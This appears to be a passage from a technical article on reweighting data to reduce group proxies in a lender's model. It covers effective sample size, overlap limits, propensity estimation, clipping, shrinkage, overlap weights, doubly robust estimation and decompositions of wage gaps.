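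Yao and Tikhonov still prefer the largest-weight test to the usual standard error calculated from the weighted sample. They prove that, for any tolerance, this standard error is likely to look small enough by some sample size that doesn't depend on how different the two distributions are. The sample size in the proof is astronomically large, so the result mainly matters in principle. But the problem also appeared when they weighted sets of 100 fair coin flips to resemble flips of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The estimated standard error was fairly small up to a million draws and was misleading about the true error, while the largest-weight test correctly flagged the small samples. They explain that a few extreme weights dominate the standard error even more than the estimate itself, because the standard error's formula squares the weights. A sample that lacks those extreme weights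 therefore has too small a standard error as well as a wrong estimate.

In the example with 40 normal features, half of the mean squared weight comes from people who appear about once in 8 billion records. If 1,000 records from one group sit at evenly spaced percentiles of the weight distribution, the formula gives an effective sample size of about 44. The true figure is 0.18, which is below the formula's minimum of 1.

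With 400 such features, nearly every record in a sample of 1,000 would have a weight of almost exactly 0.5, and the effective sample size would be about 1,000, the maximum possible. But equal weights change nothing, so the two groups' features would differ as much after weighting as before. Martino and Elvira warn that near-equal weights can occur in "catastrophic scenarios", such as when every draw comes from one tail of the target distribution.

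An average weight below 1 can be a sign of this problem, as it can of missing overlap. The average is 0.5 with 400 features and about 0.85 in the evenly spaced sample with 40 features. Software that rescales the weights to average 1 removes this sign.

### How many records are enough

Chatterjee and Diaconis give a general answer for known weights. Let L be the average of ln w over the target population, which is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The required sample size is roughly e^L. More precisely, if ln w typically differs from L by s, a sample somewhat larger than e^(L+s) is enough and one somewhat smaller than e^(L−s) is not. The smaller sample is inadequate in the worst case, which is estimating the average weight itself. In a sample that small, the average weight is probably still well short of 1.

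This often requires fewer records than the mean squared weight suggests. Suppose the lender uses the 40 features to make group 0 look like group 1. In the target population, ln w averages d/8 = 5 and has a standard deviation of about 3.2. The theorem puts the required sample at about 150 records, give or take a factor of 24, while the mean squared weight is about 22,000. The mean square is larger because it includes weights so rare that they hardly affect a typical sample. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, a 2016 paper that derives lower limits from both divergences, also notes that the mean squared error can be infinite while the typical error is moderate. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) still measures the required sample by the chi-squared divergence, which is reasonable for protecting against rare, very large errors as well.

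The theorem is informative only if s is small compared with L, which is not the case when the target is the two groups combined. Half of the target population then belongs to group 0 and mostly has weights near 0.5, while the other half would get far larger weights. In the example with 40 features, L is about 1.9, so the suggested sample size, e^L, is about 7 records, which is too small.

*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, November 2026) considers a series of problems in which the sample and the number of features can both grow. It proves that the weighted estimate converges to the truth if and only if w(Y)/n goes to zero, where n is the sample size and Y is a random member of the target population. This means almost everyone in the target population must have features whose weight would be negligible compared with n. With 40 features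 and 1,000 records from group 0, 23% of the target population would get a weight of more than 100, a tenth of the expected total. With 100,000 records, 3% would still get more than a tenth of the expected total.

*Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (2025) studies the required sample size when the draws do not come from an ideal distribution, and proposes further diagnostics. Estimating correlations can take more data than estimating averages. In *Phase transition for conditional covariance matrices estimated by importance sampling*, Beh, Morio and Simatos (2026) show for a class of normal distributions that the number of records per feature has to grow faster than the largest weight in the sample, so a sample that grows only in proportion to the number of features is too small. This matters to the lender because the weights are supposed to match the features'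 correlations as well as their averages.

For training a model, Cortes and colleagues limit how far the weighted loss in the sample can fall below the true loss in the weighted population. Let M be the largest possible weight and S the mean squared weight. For a model chosen in advance, with losses between 0 and 1, the shortfall is at most

2M·ln(1/δ)/(3n) + √(2S·ln(1/δ)/n),

except with probability δ. For 1,000 loan applicants and δ = 5%, this margin is 0.093 with the weights and 0.079 without them. The margin grows if the lender picks the best of many models.

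Cortes and colleagues also prove a guarantee for weights with no upper limit, as long as S is finite, but the margin shrinks more slowly. Halving it takes about 6.3 times as many records instead of 4. For bounded weights, they also prove that the error can't always be smaller than a certain amount. If the weights vary enough and the possible models include one that is always wrong, there is a fixed chance that the weighted loss of some model is off by at least √((S−1)/(4n)). A better proof therefore couldn't remove the dependence on S.

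In *Fairness under Covariate Shift*, Havaldar, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) ran into the same problem when they trained classifiers for a population whose features differed from those in the training data. Methods that estimated weights from a few records of the new population varied widely in accuracy, so the researchers designed a training objective that avoids such weights.

### When the features reveal the group

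For two groups of equal size, the accuracy with which X predicts A puts a ceiling on the effective sample size. Suppose a classifier guesses people's group from their features and is right with probability c in each group. It then takes a share 1−c of group 1 for members of group 0. In the whole population it takes half of everyone for members of group 0, so exact weighting has to raise the misclassified share of group 1 to one half. The misclassified members must therefore have an average weight of 0.5/(1−c), and the others an average of 0.5/c. The difference between these two averages alone makes the mean squared weight at least 1/(4c(1−c)), so the effective share is at most

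4c(1−c).

If a classifier can predict the sensitive attribute with 75% accuracy, the effective sample size is at most 75% of the actual sample size. This ceiling falls to 36% at 90% accuracy and 4% at 99%. At 99%, in a typical sample of 1,000 people from one group, ten should count as much as the other 990 combined. The true share can be much lower than the ceiling, as it is with 40 normally distributed features.

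The basic difficulty with reweighting is that when the features strongly predict the group, there is far more dependence between them to remove, and the lender has to rely on a few people whose features are unusual for their group to remove it. When the features barely predict the group, the weights are close to 1 and easy to use, but they also change little.

D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, examine a stricter form of overlap, in which every propensity lies between some η and 1−η. This caps the weights at P(a)/η. Standard methods need strict overlap for their guarantees unless the analyst makes further assumptions about the outcomes, but it is a strong condition when there are many features. With two equal groups, η = 0.1 and d uncorrelated features of variance 1, the difference between the groups' means, averaged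 across features, can be at most 2.67/√d. That is 0.27 standard deviations with 100 features and 0.027 with 10,000. The means can differ more if the features are strongly correlated, because each feature then adds less information.

These limits concern the population, so collecting more records does not relax them. Discarding people with extreme propensities does not help much either. D'Amour and colleagues prove that the share of people with propensities between η and 1−η is at most (1−c)/η, where c is the accuracy of the best possible classifier. If that accuracy is 99%, at most 10% of people have propensities between 0.1 and 0.9, and an analyst would have to discard the rest.

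Analysts still have good reasons to include many features. In studies of medical treatments, including more features makes it more plausible that the comparison accounts for everything relevant. But as the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains, it also makes the treatment easier to predict, so overlap becomes less plausible. For lenders, more features usually improve predictions of repayment.

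Medical images are an extreme case. *Reading Race* (2021) found that standard deep learning models can predict patients' self-reported race with high performance from several types of medical image, even after cropping, corruption or added noise. Clinical experts cannot do this. Differences in disease or body build did not explain the result. Nobody knows which of an image's thousands of pixels carry the information, so nobody can leave those pixels out. Exact weights based on the whole image would give almost everyone the same small weight, and the result would depend on the few patients whose images resemble those of another group. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs*, report that models can also learn patients' race or ethnicity from far simpler data, using vital signs alone.

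D'Amour and colleagues suggest changing the features instead of discarding people, so that the features carry less information about the group but keep what the analysis needs. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* shows that this is sometimes possible, using heart scans of White and Black participants in the UK Biobank, a large British health database. Models could tell the two groups apart, but they relied mainly on regions outside the heart, and cropping the images tightly around the heart reduced their accuracy almost to chance. Training models to outline the heart from the cropped images reduced the performance gap between White and Black participants but did not eliminate it.

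## Estimating the propensity and keeping the weights under control

A real lender has to estimate the propensities, which adds a second kind of error. Enabe and Provasi (2026), in *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks Under Covariate Shift*, split the error of a weighted training loss into sampling error and a bias from using the wrong weights. More records reduce this bias only if they also improve the weights. For losses between 0 and 1, the bias is at most the average absolute error of the weights.

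### From a classifier to a set of weights

The usual procedure has six steps:

1. Train a classifier that predicts the group A from the features X and outputs a probability, such as a logistic regression.
2. Calibrate the probabilities. Among people with an estimated propensity of about 10% for group 1, about 10% should be in group 1.
3. Use predictions only for records that the classifier did not see in training. For example, split the data into five parts and predict each part with a classifier trained on the other four.
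4. Divide each group's share of the data by the estimated propensity for the person's own group.
5. Note the average weight, which should be close to 1, and then rescale the weights so that each group's total equals its number of records.
6. Check whether the weighted groups have the same features, and revise the classifier if they don't.

To check calibration, Li and colleagues suggest sorting people into ten bands by estimated propensity and comparing the predicted and actual rates in each band. In *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision*, Choi, Grover and colleagues (2020) reweight photographs so that image generators learn from a less skewed dataset. They recommend correcting a miscalibrated classifier with Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve from the raw scores to the actual rates. They call calibration necessary but insufficient. For instance, a classifier that gives every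 loan applicant a 40% chance of being in group 1 is perfectly calibrated if 40% of applicants are in that group, but all its weights equal 1.

The classifier separates the training dataset from the target dataset instead of separating two groups, which is useful when the target population has its own dataset. Each training record's weight is the classifier's odds that the record came from the target dataset, multiplied by the size of the training dataset and divided by the size of the target dataset.

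The third step guards against memorisation. A very flexible classifier can memorise the group of every training record and give nearly everyone a propensity of 1 for their own group. Almost all the weights within a group would then be equal, and the features would differ between groups about as much as they did before weighting.

### Why an accurate classifier can give bad weights

Errors in the estimated propensity matter most when the propensity is small, because the weight divides by it. Suppose 1,000 applicants have the same features and 20 of them belong to group 1, which makes up 40% of the population. The true propensity is 0.02, so each of the 20 gets a weight of 0.4/0.02 = 20 and together they count as 400 applicants. If the classifier estimates 0.01 instead, the weight doubles to 40 and they count as 800. The same error at a propensity of 0.50 changes the weight by only 2%.

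This error barely changes the standard measures of a classifier's performance. The classifier predicts group 0 for these applicants either way, so its accuracy stays the same, and the average cross-entropy loss rises by only 0.004.

An overconfident classifier can even reverse the imbalance. In the loan data, the true propensities for group 1 are 0.18 with a long credit history and 0.67 without one. A classifier that outputs 0.01 and 0.99 instead makes the same guesses, so it is just as accurate. But its weights would change the share of people with a long history from 25% to 97% in group 1 and from 75% to 3% in group 0.

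A propensity model can also become more accurate by using features that predict the group but have nothing to do with the label. These features make the weights more extreme without removing any proxy effect that matters. Li and colleagues still prefer a rich propensity model to a sparse one, because omitting interactions can leave the groups unbalanced. They also attach little importance to conventional tests of fit, because the aim is to balance the sample rather than explain how people came to be in their groups. Precision limits how complex the model can be, since a more predictive model gives more uneven weights.

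An analyst can estimate the cost in precision before looking at any labels. If n₀ and n₁ are the group sizes and m₀ and m₁ the effective sample sizes, weighting multiplies the variance of the difference between the groups' average outcomes by about

(1/m₀ + 1/m₁) / (1/n₀ + 1/n₁).

For the loan data, this is 1.37.

### Checking balance

The most common check is the standardised difference, calculated for each feature:

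|weighted mean in group 1 − weighted mean in group 0| / √((s₁² + s₀²)/2),

where s₁² and s₀² are the unweighted variances in the two groups. For credit history, it is about 1.15 before weighting and 0 with exact weights. Many analysts accept values below 0.1.

Li and colleagues divide by the standard error √(s₁²/n₁ + s₀²/n₀) instead. The result is 17.9 for the unweighted loan data, and it grows with the sample size. They keep the unweighted variances in the denominator for every set of weights. Otherwise, a method could get a better score just by making the estimates less precise.

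Two groups can have the same average on every feature and still differ greatly. Suppose two yes/no features each occur in half of both groups, but people in group 0 have both or neither and people in group 1 have exactly one. Each feature then has a standardised difference of zero, but the two together determine which group each person is in.

A second classifier can detect such patterns. The analyst trains it to predict the group from the weighted data and tests it on held-out weighted records. If the features are balanced, it should do no better than always guessing the larger group. But a classifier too simple to detect an imbalance would also score at chance. In this example, a logistic regression without an interaction term for the two features would find nothing, while a two-level decision tree would separate the groups perfectly.

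### When estimated weights beat exact ones

Estimated weights can correct for chance variation in a particular sample, which the true weights cannot. In the previous section's sample, group 1 had 110 long histories instead of the expected 100, and the true weights gave that group a 58% share of long histories instead of 55%. Suppose the sample also contains 600 applicants from group 0, of whom 450 have a long history, as expected. The true weights then bring group 0's share to exactly 55%.

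The lender could instead estimate the propensities from the same sample. Of the 560 applicants with a long history, 110 are in group 1, so the estimated propensity is 0.196 and the weight is 2.04 instead of 2.2. With all four estimated weights, the share of applicants with a long history is 56% in both groups, the same as in the whole sample.

Hirano, Imbens and Ridder (2003), in *Efficient Estimation of Average Treatment Effects Using the Estimated Propensity Score*, proved a general version of this result. With enough data, weighting by a flexible estimate of the propensity gives the lowest variance that any well-behaved method can achieve without further assumptions. Weighting by the true propensity generally does not. Their simplest example has one yes/no feature X and an outcome Y that researchers observe for a random half of people. With the true weights, the variance of the estimated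 average, multiplied by the sample size, is

2·E[Var(Y|X)] + Var(E[Y|X]) + E[E[Y|X]²],

and estimating the weights removes the last term.

If the lender could see the repayments of a random half of the loan applicants, the variance would be 0.95 with the true propensities and 0.34 with estimated ones. Most of this reduction does not require estimation, because dividing by the actual total of the true weights, instead of the expected total, already lowers the variance to 0.35. Estimating the propensities lowers it by only another 4% here, and would lower it more if the feature predicted repayment better.

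This benefit conflicts with the advice to use held-out predictions, because propensities estimated from other records cannot correct a chance surplus in the records being weighted. It is better to fit and weight the same records when there are only a handful of features and the model is simple, but with hundreds of features and a flexible classifier, memorisation is the greater danger, so held-out predictions are better.

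### When a plausible propensity model fails

Hirano and colleagues assume that the estimated propensities converge to the true ones. Kang and Schafer (2007), in *Demystifying Double Robustness*, examined what happens when the model is somewhat wrong. They invented a survey in which each person has four independent, normally distributed traits that determine the outcome:

y = 210 + 27.4z₁ + 13.7z₂ + 13.7z₃ + 13.7z₄ + noise.

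Half the people respond, and the log-odds of responding are −z₁ + 0.5z₂ − 0.25z₃ − 0.1z₄. The average outcome is 200 among respondents and 210 in the whole population. Weighting the respondents to resemble the population is the same problem as weighting group 1 to resemble all applicants.

The analyst in this example sees only four distorted versions of the traits, such as exp(z₁/2). Standard outcome and propensity models fitted to these look trustworthy. In one sample of 200 people, the outcome regression explained 81% of the variation, and the usual checks of both models gave little reason for concern. Their fitted values also had a correlation of about 0.9 with those from the correct models.

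Kang and Schafer then drew 1,000 samples of 200 people and 1,000 samples of 1,000 people. With the wrong propensity model, the weighted estimates were biased and much less precise, and both problems got worse in the larger samples.

A rough calculation shows how this can happen. Someone with z₁ = 3 and average values for the other traits has a 4.7% probability of responding, so the correct weight, without a numerator, is 21. The wrong model treats the log-odds as linear in exp(z₁/2), which grows faster and faster as z₁ increases. The line closest to the true log-odds gives this person a probability of about 0.5% and a weight of about 180. The weights in a sample of 200 people should add up to 200, so one such respondent, with an outcome of around 292, could dominate the estimate. Such respondents are rare, but a larger sample is more likely to include one.

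### A computational limit

Even unlimited data would not guarantee good weights. Gopalan, Reingold and colleagues (2021) show in *Multicalibrated Partitions for Importance Weights* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can accurately estimate the ratio of two arbitrary distributions at every point.

Their argument uses a pseudorandom generator, a procedure that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can distinguish from a truly random one. Suppose two groups are the same size and everyone has 200 yes/no features. In group 0 the features are truly random, and in group 1 a generator produces them from a 100-bit seed. At most 2¹⁰⁰ of the 2²⁰⁰ possible feature combinations can occur in group 1, so a person with one of those 2¹⁰⁰ almost certainly belongs to group 1. Yet every efficient classifier would do no better than assigning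 everyone a propensity of 1/2.

This barrier matters less for preventing a model from using proxies than for tasks that need the ratio itself, because if no efficient algorithm can tell the groups apart, no efficient model can use the features as a proxy for the group. But the argument still rules out a general guarantee that each person's weight is accurate.

Gopalan and colleagues therefore ask for weights that are accurate over a specified collection of subgroups, such as women over 50 or renters. Even weights that add up to the right total in each subgroup can be badly distributed among its members. In some of their examples, the average weight over a subgroup's members in the target population is too low by an arbitrarily large factor, and in others it is too high.

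Their alternative sorts feature values into cells and gives each cell one weight, which must be roughly right for every subgroup within the cell. If a cell has a weight of 2, the renters and the women over 50 in it must each be about twice as common in the target population as in the data. An efficient algorithm can find such cells if a learning method can detect the subgroups whose current weights are wrong.

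### Clipping, trimming and shrinking

Most repairs make the weights less extreme but leave some imbalance or change the target population. The table shows the results of three of them on the loan data, with each group's weights rescaled to sum to its original size. The last column is the increase in predicted repayment for a long history in a model that does not use the group as an input. The increase within each group is 20 points.

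| Weights | Long history, group 0 | Long history, group 1 | Effective sample, group 0 | Effective sample, group 1 | Learned effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 25% | 600 | 400 | 24.8 points |
| Exact | 55% | 55% | 495 | 270 | 20.0 points |
| Clipped at 1.5 | 59% | 45% | 532 | 327 | 21.4 points |
| Shrunk halfway to 1 | 65% | 40% | 570 | 357 | 22.4 points |
| Overlap | 45% | 45% | 405 | 330 | 20.0 points |

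Clipping replaces every weight w above a limit c with c, so the new weight is min(w, c). It is simple and stops a single record from dominating, but it leaves the groups partly unbalanced. The resulting bias mainly affects people whose features are unusual for their group, and reweighting depends on these people to balance the groups.

A smoother version comes from a technique in importance sampling called a defensive mixture. Aeckerle-Willems, Klebanov and Weissmann (2026), in *Error Bounds for Importance Sampling with Estimated Proposal Distributions*, study samplers that draw mostly from an estimated distribution but take a fraction δ of draws from a broad, fixed one. The weights stay moderate, and they cause no bias because the draws really do come from the mixture. A lender can't redraw its applicants, but it can mix the group's feature distribution with the population's in the denominator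 of the weight. This changes w to

w / (1 − δ + δw),

which never exceeds 1/δ. With δ = 0.1, a weight of 2.2 becomes 1.96 and a weight of 50 becomes 8.5. As with clipping, the price is bias.

Trimming discards everyone whose propensity lies outside a range such as 0.1 to 0.9. The remaining people can be fully balanced, but they are a different population, and it is hard to explain who people with a "propensity between 0.1 and 0.9" are. The choice of cutoff can also change the estimate substantially. When Li and colleagues tried several cutoffs, the estimated gap in medical spending between White and Hispanic Americans ranged from $611 to $1,326.

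A fixed cutoff works especially badly when one group is small, because most people then have a low propensity to belong to it. Li and colleagues calculated the variance for two groups that differ by one standard deviation on a single feature, with one group 20 times as large as the other. Ordinary inverse-probability weights gave 2.48 times the variance of an unweighted comparison. Trimming at propensities of 0.1 and 0.9 raised the ratio to 3.31.

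Shrinkage moves every weight part of the way towards 1:

w_γ = (1 − γ)·w + γ.

The weighted features of group a then follow the mixture (1 − γ)·P(x) + γ·P(x|a), so a share γ of the original imbalance remains. With γ = 1/2, the difference in long credit histories falls from 50 points to 25, and half of the proxy effect remains in the model.

Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness*, analyse shrinkage for a simpler problem. In their February 2026 paper, the groups' shares in the training data differ from their shares in the target population, but each group's features and labels have the same distribution in both. The weights depend on the group alone, so they change how much each group counts and leave the feature differences between groups as they were. If λ is the share of the total weight that goes to group 1, the value that minimises their upper limit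 on the error is

λ = (1 − γ)·(target share) + γ·(training share).

The shrinkage γ is larger when one group has few records or when the two groups need similar models. It goes to zero as both groups grow, so full correction is best only with enough data.

The measured gains from shrinkage are small. In a simulation, group 1 made up 10% of 2,000 training records and half of the target population. The average loss was lowest, at 0.542, when group 1 got 30% of the weight. It was 0.556 with full correction (50% of the weight) and 0.551 with no correction (10%), and these differences were much smaller than the variation between runs. On census income data with the same shares, accuracy was 83.1% with shrinkage and 82.8% with no correction.

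In a more extreme test, women made up only 1% of the 500 training records but half of the test set. Full correction raised the loss from 0.409 with ordinary training to 0.427, while shrinkage lowered it only slightly, to 0.407.

Asiaee and Aryan also warn that a fairness method can appear to improve accuracy only because the comparison model was trained on the wrong mix of groups. In their demonstration, a model with a parity constraint scored 76.2%, against 74.8% for ordinary training and 77.5% for training with shrinkage. The warning is sensible, but these numbers are hard to reconcile with the more extreme test, where ordinary training on 1,000 records with an even smaller share of women scored 82.3%.

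### Overlap weights

Overlap weights give each person the propensity for the other group, so they need no cutoff. They also have the lowest variance of any weights that balance the features, if outcomes are equally variable in both groups and at every x. For a target population with tilting function h, the variance of the weighted difference between two groups is then proportional to

E[h²/(e(1−e))] / (E[h])²,

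where e is the propensity for group 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is never less than 1/E[e(1−e)], and h = e(1−e) reaches that minimum.

In the loan data, the improvement over exact weights is only 4%, because the original weights are moderate. With the 20-to-1 groups above, overlap weights give 1.06 times the variance of an unweighted comparison, compared with 2.48 times for ordinary weights. The assumption of equal variability holds only approximately for yes/no labels, which vary less when the probability is close to 0 or 1.

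The weights have another useful property if the propensities come from a logistic regression. Fitting that model by maximum likelihood makes the sum of (A − ê)·x equal to zero for every feature x in the model, where ê is the estimated propensity. Since

A − ê = A·(1 − ê) − (1 − A)·ê,

the weighted totals of each feature are the same in both groups. The average of every included feature therefore matches exactly, even if the logistic model is wrong. Combinations of features match only if the analyst includes them as well.

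Li and colleagues tested overlap weights on 5,735 critically ill patients, comparing those who had a heart catheter inserted within a day of admission with those who did not. The weights made the averages of all 72 features exactly equal in the two groups. The standard error of the difference in survival was 1.3 percentage points with overlap weights, 2.5 with inverse-probability weights and 1.4 with a trimmed analysis.

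The drawback of overlap weights is that they change the target population. *What is Overlap Weighting, How Has it Evolved, and When to Use* recommends examining any large difference between the results of overlap weights and ordinary weights, because it can reveal how much the answer depends on people who have few counterparts in the other group. A model trained with overlap weights also fits best where the groups mix. A simple model, such as a straight line, may therefore predict poorly for applicants whose features are typical of only one group, whom the lender still has to assess.

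### Solving for balance directly

Another approach skips the propensity and looks for weights that satisfy the balance conditions themselves. Entropy balancing, which the political scientist Jens Hainmueller proposed in 2012, chooses the most even weights that give a group the target averages. It minimises Σ wᵢ·ln wᵢ, subject to Σ wᵢ = 1 and to the weighted average of each listed feature equalling its target. The solution has the form

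wᵢ ∝ exp(λ₁xᵢ₁ + λ₂xᵢ₂ + …),

with one number λ for each feature.

With credit history as the only feature, the method reproduces the exact weights for the loan data. If nobody in group 1 had a long history, the calculation would fail instead of returning useless weights. But the method balances only what the analyst lists. In the example with two yes/no features, the averages already match, so every weight would equal 1 and the groups would remain perfectly distinguishable.

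Optimal transport measures the distance between two whole distributions by how far probability must move to turn one into the other. *Constrained Reweighting of Distributions* (Chakraborty, Bhattacharya and Pati, 2024) combines this distance with a preference for even weights. In one application, the paper predicts depression scores from speech features in recordings of 107 clinical interviews. Fitting the model and the weights together reduced the distance between men's and women's predicted scores from 19.32 to 0.79. However, this aligns the predictions, not the features, and the reported result was obtained without the preference for even weights, so a few people may account for most of the match.

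*Data preprocessing to mitigate bias* (Celis, Keswani and Vishnoi, 2020) uses maximum entropy to build a distribution for generating artificial records. The distribution stays close to a reweighted version of the data while keeping chosen averages fixed. Describing it takes only one number per yes/no feature, although d such features have 2ᵈ possible combinations. When the goal is equal label rates, the initial weights are proportional to 1/P(a|y), which is the label reweighing formula without its numerator P(a). The method therefore controls group sizes and label rates, but the features can still reveal the group.

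Adversarial weighting aims at the features again. Zhao, Fabbrizzi and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Reweighting Guided by Wasserstein Distance for Bias Mitigation*, keep the smaller group's weights at 1 and adjust the larger group's. A neural network called a discriminator learns to score records so that the two groups' average scores differ as much as possible. The method then shifts weight towards those members of the larger group whose scores are closest to the smaller group's, and it repeats both steps during training. If the larger group has N members and the smaller one n, the weights must satisfy

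Σ wᵢ = n and Σ (wᵢ − n/N)² ≤ T·n.

The second condition limits how uneven they can be, and the researchers set T to 5.

In photographs of celebrities, with 70% men and 30% women, the weights reduced the distance between the groups' learned features from 15.87 to 0.23. Men in suits with short hair got the lowest weights, and men with longer hair the highest. For a classifier that detected hats, the weights reduced the gap between men's and women's rates of positive predictions from 6.0 points to 0.8, while accuracy fell from 95.1% to 94.7%. On census income data, the gap fell from 17.8 points to 1.3 with almost no loss of accuracy. Weights that depended only on the group raised it to 21.0 instead.

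The gaps in error rates changed less consistently. On the census data, the gap in false negative rates rose from 6.1 to 7.2 points. The paper's proof of demographic parity covers only the weighted dataset. In the unweighted data, people's features still differ by group, so balancing the training features would not by itself explain such a large drop in the prediction gap there. Zhao and colleagues warn that a discriminator may misjudge the distance between two distributions, so a separate balance check is necessary.

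### Doubly robust estimation

Doubly robust estimation combines the weights with a model of the outcome, so that an error in one of them does no harm if the other is right. To estimate the repayment rate that group 1 would have with the whole population's features, the lender first predicts repayment for all n applicants as if they were in group 1, and then corrects the average with group 1's weighted errors:

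(1/n)·Σ m̂(xᵢ,1) + (1/n)·Σ (Yᵢ − m̂(xᵢ,1)) / P̂(1|xᵢ).

Here m̂ is the outcome model and P̂ is the estimated propensity. The first sum covers everyone, and the second covers only group 1. In the loan data, the correct answer is 71%. The table uses an outcome model that wrongly predicts 70% for everyone and a propensity model that wrongly gives everyone a propensity of 1/2.

| Outcome model | Propensity model | Estimate |
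|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 71% |
| Wrong | Right | 71% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 66% |

With both models wrong, the correction makes things worse, since the wrong outcome model by itself gives 70%.

Supporters of doubly robust methods had argued that the bias would be small if either the propensity model or the outcome model was nearly correct. Kang and Schafer tested this with an artificial survey in which both models looked nearly correct. Many of the doubly robust methods beat simple inverse-probability weighting, but none beat an ordinary regression that predicted the missing outcomes and ignored the propensities. Methods that used inverse probabilities as weights, doubly robust or not, were sensitive to errors when some estimated propensities were small.

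The journal published Kang and Schafer's paper with four comments and a rejoinder. Tsiatis and Davidian (2007), in *Comment*, praised the paper for studying the simplest version of the problem, and described the dispute as one between statisticians who model outcomes and those who rely on weighting. Kang and Schafer acknowledged that one example cannot represent every missing-data problem. Their result is a good reason to distrust small estimated propensities, but it does not show that regression is generally safer. Regression has to extrapolate when the groups differ greatly, and in this simulation respondents differed only moderately from nonrespondents.

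Doubly robust estimation also works with overlap weights, which avoid dividing by small propensities. Combining the two is usually more precise than using overlap weights alone, according to *What is Overlap Weighting, How Has it Evolved, and When to Use*.

For training a model on X alone, the lender can replace each label with a corrected one,

Σₐ P(a)·m̂(xᵢ,a) + w(aᵢ,xᵢ)·(Yᵢ − m̂(xᵢ,aᵢ)),

and fit the model to these new labels without weights. Their average at each x is m(x) if either the outcome model or the propensity model is right. The individual labels can look strange, however. With exact models, an applicant from group 1 with a long history gets a label of 1.30 after repaying and −0.90 after defaulting. Squared loss can handle such values, but training software that expects a yes or a no cannot.

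## Comparing groups as if they had the same features

The weights can also be used to compare groups without training a model. In the loan data, 85% of group 0 and 65% of group 1 repay, and part of this 20-point gap exists because long credit histories are more common in group 0. To measure that part, the lender can use the weights to estimate how often group 0 would repay if its credit histories were distributed like group 1's. DiNardo, Fortin and Lemieux (1996), in *Labor Market Institutions and the Distribution of Wages, 1973-1992*, introduced this use of weights to the study of wages, and economists now apply it to many gaps between groups.

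### Splitting a gap into two parts

To give group a the features of group b, the analyst weights each member of group a by

w(x) = P(x|b) / P(x|a) = [P(b|x) / P(a|x)] · [P(a) / P(b)].

The first bracket is the odds weight introduced earlier, and the second keeps the group's total weight unchanged.

In the loan data, the weights that make group 0 look like group 1 are 0.25/0.75 = 0.33 for applicants with a long history and 0.75/0.25 = 3 for the others. Group 0's 450 and 150 applicants then count as 150 and 450. Their repayment rates are still 90% and 70%, so the weighted group repays 0.25 · 90% + 0.75 · 70% = 75% of the time. This figure splits the gap in two:

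85% − 65% = (85% − 75%) + (75% − 65%).

The 10 points between 85% and 75% are the difference within group 0 under two mixes of credit history. Economists call this the explained part of the gap, or the composition effect. The other 10 points, between 75% and 65%, are the difference between the two groups when both have the same mix. Economists call this the unexplained part or, in studies of pay, the wage structure effect.

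"Explained" here describes only how the gap between the groups is divided. Group 1 may have fewer long histories because banks refused it credit in the past, and the explained part would then include the effect of those refusals. The unexplained part includes unequal treatment and every relevant difference missing from the data. Interpreting either part as a causal effect requires further assumptions.

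An older method, usually named after Blinder and Oaxaca, makes the same comparison with regressions. It fits a separate regression in each group and feeds one group's features into the other group's regression. *Propensity Score Reweighting and Changes in Wage Distributions* (DiNardo, 2002) proves that the two methods give identical numbers when there is one categorical feature. In the loan data, a regression for group 0 predicts 90% and 70%, and averaging these predictions over group 1's credit histories gives 75% again. Several categorical features can count as one if the analyst treats every combination as its own category.

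Reweighting and linear regression can disagree when features are continuous. *Decomposition Methods in Economics* (Fortin, Lemieux and Firpo, 2010) recommends reweighting even for a simple gap in averages, because a linear regression gives a biased split of the gap when the true relationship isn't linear. However, reweighting does not easily divide the explained part of the gap among individual features, except for yes/no features such as union membership.

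### Reweighting a whole distribution of wages

Researchers can compute any statistic from weighted records, including a median, a variance or the share of people below some wage. DiNardo, Fortin and Lemieux needed this to study why wages in the United States became much more unequal between 1979 and 1988. They wanted to know which parts of the wage distribution each possible cause affected. The groups they compared were workers from different years of a large government survey.

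DiNardo and colleagues pooled the workers from both years, fitted a model to predict each worker's year from their features, and converted its predictions into odds weights. To show the whole distribution, they drew a kernel density estimate (a smoothed histogram) in which each worker counted in proportion to their weight.

Changes in union membership illustrate the idea. Among men with 12 years of education and 10 to 30 years of experience, 47% belonged to a union in 1979 and 35% in 1988. Each union member in this group in 1988 therefore gets a weight of 0.47/0.35 = 1.34, and each non-member gets 0.53/0.65 = 0.82. The weighted distribution combines 1988 wages with 1979 rates of union membership. It generally shows higher wages than the actual 1988 distribution, although the difference shrinks among the best-paid men.

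The full analysis also covered experience, schooling, race, industry, occupation and other features. The minimum wage, whose real value had fallen by 27%, needed a different technique because it isn't a feature of a worker. DiNardo and colleagues replaced the part of the 1988 wage distribution at or below the old minimum with the corresponding part from 1979, adjusted for changes in the workforce. By this estimate, the fall in the minimum wage explains up to 25% of the increase in the standard deviation of log wages for men and up to 30% for women. Most earlier research had found the minimum wage relatively unimportant.

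The minimum-wage estimate assumes that a higher minimum would not have put anyone out of work or changed any wage above it. DiNardo and colleagues argue that relaxing either assumption would make the estimated effect on inequality larger.

DiNardo and colleagues changed one factor at a time, so the effect assigned to each factor depended on the order. They repeated the analysis in reverse order and found that unions and the minimum wage still mattered. A harder problem is that wages respond to the mix of workers. If unions had kept their members, non-union employers might have paid differently too. The result is the wage distribution for workers with 1979 features paid on the 1988 scale, and DiNardo and colleagues admit that calling it the distribution that "would have prevailed" is a "misuse of language".

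Changes in features can explain more of the change in wages at some points in the distribution than at others, which a split of average wages would miss. Fortin and colleagues weighted data on American men from 1983–85 to resemble those of 2003–05. Changes in features accounted for much of the growth in the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles of wages, but changes in pay for given features mattered more for the widening of the top half of the distribution and the narrowing of the bottom half.

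### The choice of reference group

The lender could also have given group 1 the credit histories of group 0. Group 1 would then repay 0.75 · 80% + 0.25 · 60% = 75% of the time, and the gap would again split into two parts of 10 points each. The two results match because the groups' repayment rates differ by 10 points at both levels of credit history.

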